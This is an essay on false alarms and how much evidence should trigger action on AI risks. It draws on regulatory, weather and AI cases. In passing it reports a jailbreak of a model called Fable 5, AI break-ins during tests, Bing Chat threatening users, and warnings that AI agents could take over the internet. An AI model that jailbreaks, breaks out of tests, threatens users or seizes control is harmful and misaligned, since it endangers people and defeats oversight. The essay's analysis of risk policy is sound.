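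| Fable 5, 2026 | A jailbreak | Weak, on the public record | Government order that took two models offline | Yes | Over 18 days of lost access and lasting uncertainty | Disproportionate; danger unproven |

In most of these cases, the evidence was strong for one part of the danger and weak for another. The threshold for acting applies to the probability of the whole chain of events that leads to harm, which can be low even when there is good evidence for one link, such as the spread of a virus.

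### Bundled decisions

Several responses that people later regretted combined decisions that officials could have made separately. In 1976 the American government made a single decision to produce a vaccine and give it to everyone, and in 2009 some European contracts tied vaccine orders to the declaration of a pandemic. The order against Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, although the jailbreak did not involve it. Many organisations preparing for Y2K similarly checked trivial devices as well as payroll systems.

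Bundling explains why some responses were disproportionate, but not why people regret so many decisions about warnings. It does not explain the two misses in the table, which include the deadliest volcanic case. In Colombia in 1985 and in most countries in early 2020, the warning committed officials to very little, and they acted too late. Separating decisions helps only if somebody is sure to make the later one in time. Bundling also does not explain why residents of Long Valley resented a notice that committed nobody to anything.

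### Missing records

Disputes also tend to last when nobody recorded evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Nobody gathered the results of the Y2K tests, and the government has not published its tests of Fable 5. By contrast, later observers could compare the original fears with what happened in countries that vaccinated few people in 1976 and after the eventual release of GPT-2.

La Soufrière is an exception because evacuating a town does not change what a volcano does. We know that the explosions of 1976–77 would have killed few people, if any, had the residents stayed. People still disagree about whether magma had risen and how much risk justified leaving. The swine flu campaign also still had defenders after the danger proved unreal. Better records can show whether a danger existed, but people may still disagree about how much risk was acceptable.

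### Who pays

The people harmed by a false alarm are often not those a missed danger would harm. The AI cases show this most clearly. Fable 5's users lost a tool when the government suspended it, while an attack could have hit organisations that had never used it. Anthropic's customers waited for a Mythos-class model partly so that other people's software would be safer.

In some cases, the people who bore the burden of a precaution were also the ones it was meant to protect. Evacuees in Guadeloupe lost wages and livestock, but they were also the people an eruption would have killed. A bank that repaired its computers for 2000 paid for its own protection. The swine flu vaccine was meant to protect the same people who accepted the risk of its side effects, though the few who were paralysed suffered far more than the rest. In all these cases, the person deciding bore little of the direct burden.

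Ten famous cases cannot show how often alarms prove false, because alarms tend to become famous when they go badly or cause an argument. An estimate needs a larger, more systematically chosen sample.

### A study of 88 alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, looked for such a sample in health and environmental regulation. They were answering critics of the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should sometimes act against a possible serious harm before the science is settled. The critics argued that it would lead to many needless rules.

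Two of the researchers, Hansen and Tickner, present the work again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's series *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The agency included the chapter to fill a gap in the first volume, published in 2001, which covered only ignored warnings. That volume's editors had invited industry representatives to submit examples of needless precaution but received no suitable ones.

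In the study, a case counted as a regulatory false positive only if regulators had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban or a compulsory label. Further research or a public statement did not count as regulation. Later evidence also had to give at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose the suspected risk.

The researchers searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. This produced 88 alleged false positives, most of them from a handful of books. They then checked each against reviews by international bodies, turning to national agencies and journal articles where no such review existed. When expert bodies disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive. The chapter sorts the cases as follows:

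| Category | Cases | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The jury is still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Real risk | 28 | There is evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | Regulators took no action | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Critics overlooked another hazard | Nuclear power |
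| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | The case meets both conditions | Saccharin |

Swine flu in 1976 is one of the four false positives. Hansen and Tickner report that legal claims eventually cost the government $83 million, on top of the campaign itself, but they do not think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong given what scientists knew. The others are:

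- *Saccharin.* In 1977 the United States required a warning label on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism did not appear to apply to humans.
- *Food irradiation.* American regulators stopped approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food in the late 1960s, after animal studies raised concerns, and resumed only in the 1980s. International reviews found the food safe to eat.
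- *Southern corn leaf blight.* In 1971 the US agriculture department planned for extra planting because it expected a crop disease to be as destructive as it had been the year before. The disease returned but did much less damage.

Food irradiation is the most similar of the four cases to withholding an AI model, because regulators held back a useful technology. Substitutes such as better hygiene in food factories reduced the loss to consumers.

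### Why four in 88 is not a false-alarm rate

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are rare compared with ignored dangers, and that fear of false positives should not prevent justified precaution. They may be right about precaution, but their study cannot show that false positives are comparatively rare, because they did not count ignored dangers in a comparable sample, and the cases in the first volume of *Late Lessons* were included because people had ignored the warnings.

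The sample came from published complaints about overreaction, and some of these were about real hazards, including global warming, damage to the ozone layer, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. Hansen and Tickner suggest that some industry groups deliberately claim overregulation to protect their products, which would help explain why so many real hazards appear. The 4.5% share is therefore better evidence of how reliable these complaints are than of how reliable regulators are. The sample also omits needless rules that nobody complained about in print.

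The definition also lowers the count. Scientists can rarely show with high confidence that something is harmless. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If all 32 undecided cases proved harmless, the number of false positives would rise from four to 36, or 41% of the sample. Excessive rules against small but real risks would not count as false positives, although critics of precaution complain about them too.

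Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argues that the researchers also labelled many uncertain risks as real. For example, he says they treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. By such standards, even a nonexistent risk could be classed as real. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the finding that genuine false positives are few.

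Alarms that nobody acted on also make it harder to tell how often alarms prove false. Large medical studies found no link between autism and the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella. That scare was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but the study excluded it because no regulator had restricted the vaccine. It appears on the list only because people wrote about it. A warning that an agency quietly dismissed may leave no public record, whether it was right or wrong.

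The share of false alarms is much higher in a different sample. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, describes 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher had chosen them because they were controversial, not because anyone had called them overreactions. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than when they came from officials or campaigners. The amount of news coverage made no difference to how often warnings were right.

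### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings in the United States are a better source for a false-alarm rate because the National Weather Service checks every one. It counts a warning as false if no tornado follows. Its *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* lists false-alarm rates of 76%, 74% and 77% for fiscal years 2003 to 2005.

The rate has fallen only slightly since. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) report in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration’s National Weather Service* that the agency's current goal is a rate of no more than 71%, and that the agency met its goal in nine of the 12 years to 2022. About seven in ten warnings therefore still appear to be false.

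A system with this record can be well worth having. Under the formula for the action threshold, a warning with a 30% chance of being right is worthwhile if a correct warning does at least 2.3 times as much good as a false one does harm. Taking shelter usually takes little time and effort, while a correct warning can save lives. The 2.3 ratio applies to the average warning, and forecasters need a larger benefit to justify their least certain ones.

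Reducing false alarms can mean missing more real dangers. In 2005 the National Weather Service explained that, with the methods it then had, detecting more tornadoes meant issuing more false warnings. Emergency managers and journalists had called this trade-off "tolerable" if it gave them more notice, but their view doesn't show how the public responds to false warnings.

After a series of deadly tornadoes in spring 2011, forecasters appear to have raised their threshold for issuing warnings. Bewley and colleagues could not establish why, but they cite research suggesting that an effort to avoid false alarms led to fewer warnings, more tornadoes without warnings and less time to take shelter. More recently, Gerard (2026), in *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings*, points to an apparent tornado in New Mexico that forecasters issued no warning for, though it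 showed clearly on radar.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the grade of warning. *Reflecting on a Decade of Formalized Tornado Emergencies* (Wolff, Goodnight and colleagues, 2025) examined all 89 of the highest-grade warnings issued under the current system from 2014 to 2023. These made up less than 1% of tornado warnings, and very few were false. But they covered only 55% of tornadoes in the second-strongest category and 41% of those that killed three or more people. In 91% of cases radar already showed flying debris, so forecasters kept false alarms low partly by waiting until a tornado was on the ground.

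### What these rates imply for AI

These shares range from under 5% to over 70%, and none of them can serve as the probability that an AI alarm is false. They describe published complaints, public controversies and weather warnings, which were selected in different ways and judged by different standards. If one of them were used as the starting probability for AI, the resulting estimate would depend largely on which one was chosen.

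Tornado warnings are valuable despite their many false alarms, but that does not justify every false alarm about AI, because many restrictions are far more disruptive than taking shelter. If a needless restriction did as much harm as a needed one did good, imposing restrictions based on warnings that were wrong 70% of the time would do more harm than good.

Forecasters can also learn from about 1,400 tornadoes a year, and they usually know soon after a warning whether it was right. There have been few public alarms about AI models, and people still disagree about whether some of them were right. Three false alarms in a row would be weak evidence that most such alarms are false, since this would happen about 5% of the time even if 63% of them were real. The models also change quickly, so we can infer little from GPT-2's record about a model that can write exploits.

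Some narrower AI alarms are easier to check, such as Mythos Preview's reports of software flaws. But the false-alarm rate for these reports measures how well the model finds flaws, not how often warnings against releasing a model are right. To estimate how often such warnings are right, developers and governments would have to record every serious one, including those they dismissed, along with the predicted outcome and timeframe.

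## What false alarms do to the credibility of later warnings

In the formula for the action threshold, the cost *C* includes any harm a false alarm does to later warnings. The cry-wolf effect, named after Aesop's fable, is a fall in people's response to warnings after earlier ones proved false. Even a small effect matters when the stakes are high. In the earlier example, a needless action loses 1 unit and a needed one gains 99. If a false alarm also destroys 2% of the benefit of one later warning about a real danger, it loses about 2 more units, and the threshold for acting rises from 1% to nearly 3%.

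Most measurements of the effect come from weather warnings.

### Tornadoes, hurricanes and salted roads

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 across places with different shares of false warnings. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12–29% more people and injured 14–32% more, other things being equal. False alarms and short notice did about equal harm, so they concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more of one to get less of the other. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning or took shelter, so this evidence for a cry-wolf effect is indirect.

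Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked 804 people in 17 American counties what they had done during a recent tornado or tornado warning. Their interviewers telephoned households between 2008 and 2010, within a month of each event. Each extra percentage point in a county's false-alarm rate reduced the odds that a person had taken any protective action by about 2%. At that rate, if a county's false-alarm rate were ten points higher, a 60% chance of acting would fall to about 55%.

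People hardly noticed the false alarms that seemed to affect them. About 65% rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, although more than half the warnings in most areas were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they acted. People may learn from experience without being able to state a rate, but something else about the counties could also explain the pattern. The 804 interviews covered at most 17 different false-alarm rates, and only 11% of the households sampled responded. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the result.

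Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that a county's actual false-alarm rate in the south-eastern United States did not predict whether people there took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to act.

Research on hurricanes has also found that false alarms have little effect. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for two hurricanes, Bertha and then Fran, and both came ashore in North Carolina instead. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter had interviewers question 271 residents at shops in two South Carolina resorts less than two weeks after Fran. Of those residents, 42% had evacuated for Bertha and 60% for Fran, and 76% had made the same choice both times. About a fifth said they would not leave for the next hurricane, but most of that group had stayed home for both storms,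 and only a few blamed the earlier false alarms.

The rise from 42% to 60% does not rule out a cry-wolf effect, because Fran was the stronger storm and even more people might have left if Bertha had not missed. Dow also thought that officials had lost credibility. When she asked residents for the most reliable source of information, 15–18% named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, and only 6–8% named the governor's office. But nobody had asked these residents before Bertha, so the spread of cable television could explain the gap just as well as the false alarms.

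An experiment can separate these causes. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20%. A computer advised the students when to salt. The researchers varied how probable a freeze had to be before the computer advised salting, and showed some students the probability as well as the advice. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) gives the full results for 354 of the students.

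| Chance of a freeze at which the computer advised salting | Share of that advice that was a false alarm | Average loss per night, advice only | Average loss per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

The losses are expected values, so luck with the weather doesn't affect them. Students did worst when there were the most false alarms, but switching from the 20% rule to the 30% rule did not significantly change their losses, their trust or how often they followed the advice. Showing them the probability helped much more. Under the 20% rule, it cut their expected losses by $59 a night and made them significantly more likely to follow the computer's advice.

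Salting every night would have cost $1,000 a night, so students who saw only the advice did worse, on average, than if they had ignored it and always salted. The experiment did not test false-alarm rates below 53%, and students playing for a few dollars may behave differently from people protecting their homes.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things. Dow asked about two evacuations in one summer, while Simmons and Sutter, like Trainor and colleagues, compared places where false alarms had been more or less common for years. According to Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing for the Warning Research Centre at University College London, this difference matters because a single false alarm usually does little harm to later warnings if the public understands why it happened, but warnings about hazards with a high rate of false alarms become less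 effective over time. Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026) also reports that people generally keep responding as long as they understand the basis for the warning.

People on the Carolina coast could watch a hurricane on television for days and see it turn north, but a tornado warning gives people only minutes. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no routine way of telling the public afterwards that a warning was false, or why. Some people also treat a false alarm as a lucky escape. Robin Dillon's *Close encounters* explains that a near miss can make people more or less likely to evacuate next time, depending partly on the kind of near miss.

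Repeated, unexplained false alarms probably reduce people's response to later warnings somewhat, but a single well-explained one may do no damage. Most people cannot check warnings about AI, just as they cannot check tornado warnings, and it often takes much longer to establish whether an AI warning was false.

### The charge against AI safety advocates

At a conference in late 2024, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist for the *New York Times*, said that people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because AI systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". At the same event, the investor Sarah Guo argued that people had once had the same fear about everything from trains to electricity. Her history is doubtful. Some Victorian doctors feared that rail travel drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers objected to overhead electric wires after a series of fatal accidents,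 but these were fears of local harm, and the one about the wires was reasonable.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, gives more recent examples. He accuses technology executives and researchers of warning for years about lost jobs, loss of control and extinction, and writes that "none of that has come to pass". These are the main warnings that he and other critics have in mind, with what people actually predicted:

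- *The extinction warning of May 2023.* Industry leaders declared that AI posed a risk of extinction, but gave no date.
- *The pause letter of 2023.* Its signatories asked developers to stop training the most powerful models for six months. They did not predict a catastrophe by any particular time.
- *Geoffrey Hinton's forecast.* In 2023 Hinton, a pioneer of the field, expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years. That forecast can't fail before 2043.
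- *Evan Hubinger's estimate.* Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, recently gave a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone in the next ten years or so. Even if he is right about the odds, humanity would survive nine times out of ten.
- *Lost jobs.* Jones names no forecaster and no date, so there is nothing to check.
- *GPT-2.* OpenAI worried about spam and propaganda when it withheld this model in 2019, and admitted that it was unsure.
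- *Low limits on computing power.* In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations, which it thought might threaten humanity's existence if badly misaligned. Companies had already released models above that limit, and no disaster followed.

The last example supports the critics best, because the proposed rule would have placed heavy duties on models that turned out to be fairly harmless. Still, a rule isn't a prediction, since a sensible rule can guard against something improbable. The rest of the list contains no failed predictions of catastrophe, but it also contains hardly any predictions that could have failed by now. People have some reason to be impatient with warnings that no evidence could yet contradict.

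Jones thinks an AI that builds biological weapons or attacks essential services is a serious risk, and he complains that exaggeration distracts from it.

### How quickly a warner should lose trust

Suppose a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless run up the hill. The villagers should then accept as many as 99 false alarms for every real one. But a neighbour who owns only a few of the sheep might suffer just ten times as much from an attack as from a wasted run, and would accept at most nine. If one alarm in 50 is real, the boy is right to keep raising the alarm, even though the neighbour is also right to ignore it.

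Someone who thinks an AI model might kill millions of people will accept far more false alarms than a business that depends on the model and expects little harm from it. Even if they agree about the odds, each may think the other unreasonable.

The blogger Scott Alexander makes a different defence in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He imagines a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and the patient is fine both times. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander saw the same reasoning in the debate over a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for very large AI models. Critics objected that safety advocates had already worried about models a hundredth and a tenth of that size, and that those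 had proved safe.

How much trust someone should lose after false alarms depends on the probability behind each warning. Alexander compares two theories, one under which each step has a 2% chance of disaster and one under which there is no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the theories are equally likely should still give the first a 48.5% chance of being true after three steps without a disaster, and about 35% after 30. If the chance of disaster under the first theory were instead 90% per step, three steps without a disaster would reduce its chance of being true to about 0.1%.

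Alexander accepts that repeated false alarms can discredit someone, such as a pundit who announces before every election that one party will abolish democracy if it wins. A drug becomes more dangerous as the dose rises, but the risk to democracy does not necessarily grow with each election, so a string of failed predictions is good evidence that the pundit overestimates it. He argues that AI is like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI never became powerful enough to be dangerous.

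His defence works for people who say how likely the danger is. A person who warns only that a model "could be catastrophic" might mean a 2% chance or a 90% chance, so nobody can tell how much trust to withdraw after a false alarm. Listeners will probably assume a high chance, since people seldom raise the alarm about something they call unlikely, and will then withdraw more trust than the warner deserves to lose.

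### The missing fire alarm

People may also fail to act because they are afraid of looking foolish. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to warn about advanced AI, bases an argument on a 1968 experiment. The psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reacted. A student alone responded 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they all see calm people around them.

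Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm lets people leave a building without embarrassment, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. It has this effect even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He claims that there will be no such alarm for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. No event before it arrives will make it socially safe for everyone to react, so he concludes that people who are waiting for one should act on the signs they can already see.

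Grace (2021), who studies the future of AI, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to react, but thinks Yudkowsky has misunderstood fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, a fire alarm also rang, but a person surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. She suggests that alarms help more modestly, by giving a nervous person objective evidence to point to. Groups usually recognise a danger without an alarm, as evidence builds up, people argue about it, and a few risk looking silly by speaking first. Grace concludes that people should correct for their own reluctance to seem afraid and look for ways to make seeming afraid less embarrassing for others.

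Later research supports the idea that embarrassment keeps people quiet. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants. People were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted resources if nothing happened. A society that punishes false alarms harshly will therefore hear fewer warnings, both false and true, and the true warnings it misses are harder to count than the false alarms it avoids.

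The events of 2026 fit Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's. After the summer's break-ins during tests, two former Anthropic safety researchers warned publicly in September that threats to humanity's survival were getting too little attention, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Days later, Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Concern grew with the evidence, without any single event making everyone react at once. People still disagreed, however, and Jones published his article the following month.

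### Rival laboratories and the profit motive

Companies building AI are an important audience for warnings, but they have a particular reason to doubt warnings from one another. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, describes two laboratories, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each must decide whether to start an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory gains ground if it persuades its rival to slow down, so the rival must consider whether the evidence exaggerates the danger.

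In the model, each laboratory sets its threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its place in the race, so even a compelling warning does not lead the laboratories to act together. A laboratory that shares only its most frightening evidence to strengthen its warning can also make its rival trust that evidence less. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it independently.

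A simple calculation, separate from the model, shows how much selective disclosure weakens a warning. Suppose a test gives an alarming result for 50% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. If a laboratory announces one test in advance and the result is alarming, the likelihood ratio is 10. Now suppose the laboratory runs 20 such tests and reveals only one alarming result. A safe model would produce at least one alarming result 64% of the time, and a dangerous model almost always would, so the ratio falls to about 1.6. A rival who doesn't know how many tests the laboratory ran has to assume something like the second case.

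Developers might not slow down even if they trusted a warning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another model of an AI race, predicts that even a limited disaster would do little to slow them. They would believe the danger was greater, but each would still want to deploy first because the winner would take almost everything. In that model, a disaster helps only if it is severe enough to change what developers stand to gain or lose, for example by making them liable for harm. To have any effect, a warning may need both verification, so that developers believe it, and liability, so that they have less incentive to race.

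The public has its own reason to be suspicious, because companies may profit from seeming dangerous. Jones calls this "criti-hype", meaning criticism of one's own product that advertises its power. He writes that when he hears of a new catastrophe, he cannot tell whether it is real or a sale of shares is coming. He also suspects that companies ask for regulation because the expense of complying would hold back smaller rivals.

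The suspicion is partly reasonable. If a company would issue a warning whether or not its model was dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind. A warning is better evidence when the company gives something up to issue it. Anthropic gave up sales when it limited access to Mythos Preview, but it also gained a lot of publicity, and an outsider can't easily tell which was worth more. This problem affects individuals less. Jacob Coxon gave up a research job at Anthropic to warn about the risk of extinction. But as Jones points out, Coxon gave little detail about how the extinction would happen. A sincere warning without evidence shows what the person believes, but nobody else can check whether it's right.

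### Whether credibility has fallen

Jones says that the public increasingly does not know what to believe, but he cites no survey that shows this. He does cite one figure that points the other way. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reported that 89% of the public support regulating AI, which people who had stopped listening to warnings would be unlikely to want. They might, however, want regulation because of bias, copyright or lost jobs rather than extinction. Someone can also worry about AI and still think that the companies exaggerate. To detect a cry-wolf effect, pollsters would need to ask the same people whether they believe AI warnings before and after a false alarm.

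The American government shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a day after Amazon's chief executive reported a way around its safeguards. That speed suggests that policymakers still take warnings seriously. But the warning came from a large company and concerned hacking, so it is weak evidence of how officials treat safety advocates who warn of extinction. Officials' reaction to the next report of a jailbreak will be a more relevant test, now that many security specialists have told them the last one was trivial.

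Technical experts seem to judge each alarm separately. For example, some people who signed the letter against the Fable 5 order had warned about Mythos in April. Experts can do this because they understand the subject well enough to weigh the evidence, and they object when they cannot see it, as Bruce Schneier did over Mythos Preview. Withholding evidence may reduce experts' trust in a warner more than a false alarm does.

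There is no good evidence yet that false alarms about AI have made people less willing to believe later warnings. Research on weather warnings suggests that they could, particularly if false alarms become frequent and nobody explains them.

### Protecting later warnings

Stating a probability is the best-tested remedy. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, it improved decisions and compliance even when more than 60% of the advice was a false alarm. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source, although people who issue warnings sometimes worry that it will make them look weak. Twenty-three of the studies found no detectable effect in either direction.

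A probability is more useful with a deadline and a description of what would count as an error. In September Amodei cautioned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Unlike most people who give warnings, he specified a period, but "might" could mean 5% or 50%. If nothing has happened by September 2027, his supporters can say that the safeguards worked, while his critics can say that he raised a false alarm. He could prevent much of that argument by stating now how likely the takeover is with and without particular safeguards, and what signs should appear beforehand if he is right.

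Forecasters have a standard measure for scoring such statements, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A person who gave a 2% chance to a disaster that never came scores 0.0004, and one who gave it 90% scores 0.81. If the disaster does come, their scores are 0.96 and 0.01. When the events are rare, a few scores are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If ten separate warnings each gave a 10% chance and every estimate was correct, none of the events would happen about 35% of the time. People who issue warnings and want a track record also need to make many smaller predictions, such as when a model will first complete a particular kind of attack unaided.

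Mackie found that explaining a false alarm limits the damage. The explanation should make clear whether the danger never existed or whether somebody removed it, because people who had repaired their computers for 2000 got little credit when the New Year passed quietly. Corrections are just as important when the first statement was too reassuring. Anthropic made such a correction in September, when it withdrew its July reading of the test break-ins. An organisation that corrects its errors in only one direction will look as though it is choosing its evidence, and its rivals and the public will discount what it tells them next.

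## How much evidence should trigger action on AI

In the earlier example, *C* was 1, *N* was 99 and the action threshold was 1%. If each false alarm also does 4 units of damage to the credibility of later warnings, *C* rises to 5 and the threshold becomes

5 / (5 + 99) = 5/104, or about 4.8%.

The warning sign in that example raised the probability of danger from 0.5% to about 2.5%. That no longer justifies full action, though a more limited measure might still be worth taking. To justify full action, a sign would now have to be about ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, up from about twice as likely before.

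Missing a real danger can also damage credibility, but counting that damage lowers the threshold only slightly. If a miss did the same 4 units of damage, *N* would rise from 99 to 103 and the threshold would fall to 4.6%.

### Disputed inputs

The answer can change with the inputs, despite the precise-looking figures. With the same credibility cost and warning sign, someone who initially put the danger at 0.1% would now put it at 0.5%, while someone who started at 2% would put it at about 9%. Only the second person should act. The threshold would fall to 0.25% if *N* were 1,999, so both should act, and rise to 21% if *N* were 19, so neither should.

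People disagree about AI by more than this. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within about a decade. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think estimating such a probability is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to check it against.

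*N* is also uncertain. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) start their estimate of AI-assisted hacking from $500 billion a year for all cybercrime, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. All their results go up or down with that figure. They have even less evidence for biological weapons, because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks in modern times.

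*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method for modelling AI risk. Engineers can list most of the ways a nuclear plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways nobody has thought to list. The European Union's code of practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term.

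Calculating a threshold is more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for settling it. Two officials who reach opposite conclusions can check whether they differ over the starting probability, the possible harm or the strength of the sign, and look for evidence on that point.

### What waiting for proof requires

A regulator might prefer to block a model until tests show that it is safe. Kaur calculates how many tests that would take. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and that the model is initially as likely to be unsafe as safe. The regulator should then allow release once the odds that the model is unsafe have fallen to 1 to 100.

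In this calculation, an unsafe model gives harmful output at a stated rate and a safe model does so half as often. If the unsafe model's rate is 1 in 100, each trial without harmful output multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. It takes 915 such trials in a row to reduce those odds a hundredfold.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 915 |
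| 1 in 1,000 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 921,028 |

About half as many trials would be enough if a safe model were one that never failed. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, so such tests can rule out common failures but not rare ones. Rare failures still matter in a popular product. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests will fail about 100 times a day if it answers a million requests a day.

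Real tests need more prompts than the table shows. Designers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that passes one will probably pass the others. With 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation between them, Kaur's correction would raise the number of prompts needed from 915 to about 3,100.

The starting odds matter even more, and a regulator who chooses them largely determines the decision. At the 0.5% probability in the earlier example, the odds are 1 to 199, which is already below 1 to 100, so the same rule would allow release without a single test.

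Tests that better distinguish dangerous models from safe ones need far fewer trials. Three clean results from a procedure that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones are stronger evidence than 915 clean prompts. The trials must be independent, so a tester who tries 100 prompts and adapts each to the last has run only one trial. Developers can measure the 90% figure only by trying the procedure on a model they know to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

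### Precaution, evidence and resilience

The case for precaution is strongest where harm could be irreversible. People usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents, which works only if they survive the accidents and can repair the damage. By contrast, a government can usually lift a restriction that turns out to be needless. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a rare disaster won't happen. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had nine successful launches before the one that destroyed it.

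Uuk and colleagues add that regulators should not demand the same evidence for every risk. The evidence for a danger with a complicated chain of causes will look weaker than the evidence for a simple one, even if the danger is just as serious. After the worst losses of control, people might be unable to detect what had happened or recover from it. But Uuk and colleagues recommend steady investment in better tests, not emergency measures, and warn regulators against taking resources from work on risks with stronger evidence.

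Precaution taken to its limit means acting at any probability above zero, as the American health secretary reasoned in 1976. Precautionary reasoning also tends to leave out the irreversible harm that delay can do, for example to a patient who dies before an AI system helps to find a treatment.

Bommasani, Arora and 15 other researchers wrote *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) during the debate over SB 1047, California's safety-testing bill. They argued that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a law based on a misunderstanding of a risk may do more harm than good. They found no solid evidence, for instance, for the limits on computing power in American and European rules. A rule that measures the wrong thing burdens harmless models and may miss dangerous ones.

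They also want researchers to measure marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with existing technology. Marginal risk was the central question in the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

In the meantime, Bommasani and colleagues propose more openness from developers, reports of harmful incidents, and a blueprint that matches possible developments to policy responses. People who disagree about which developments will happen could still agree on how to respond to each one if it does.

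Demands for evidence can also be a way to delay regulation. Many people calling for evidence-based policy were critics of SB 1047 who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, according to the publication Transformer. Casper and colleagues compare such calls with the tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which stressed scientific uncertainty to postpone regulation. They also argue that companies control much of the evidence. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023, and lawyers often advise companies not to put dangers in writing. Five of the 17 researchers behind the 2024 proposal had business affiliations that it did not disclose.

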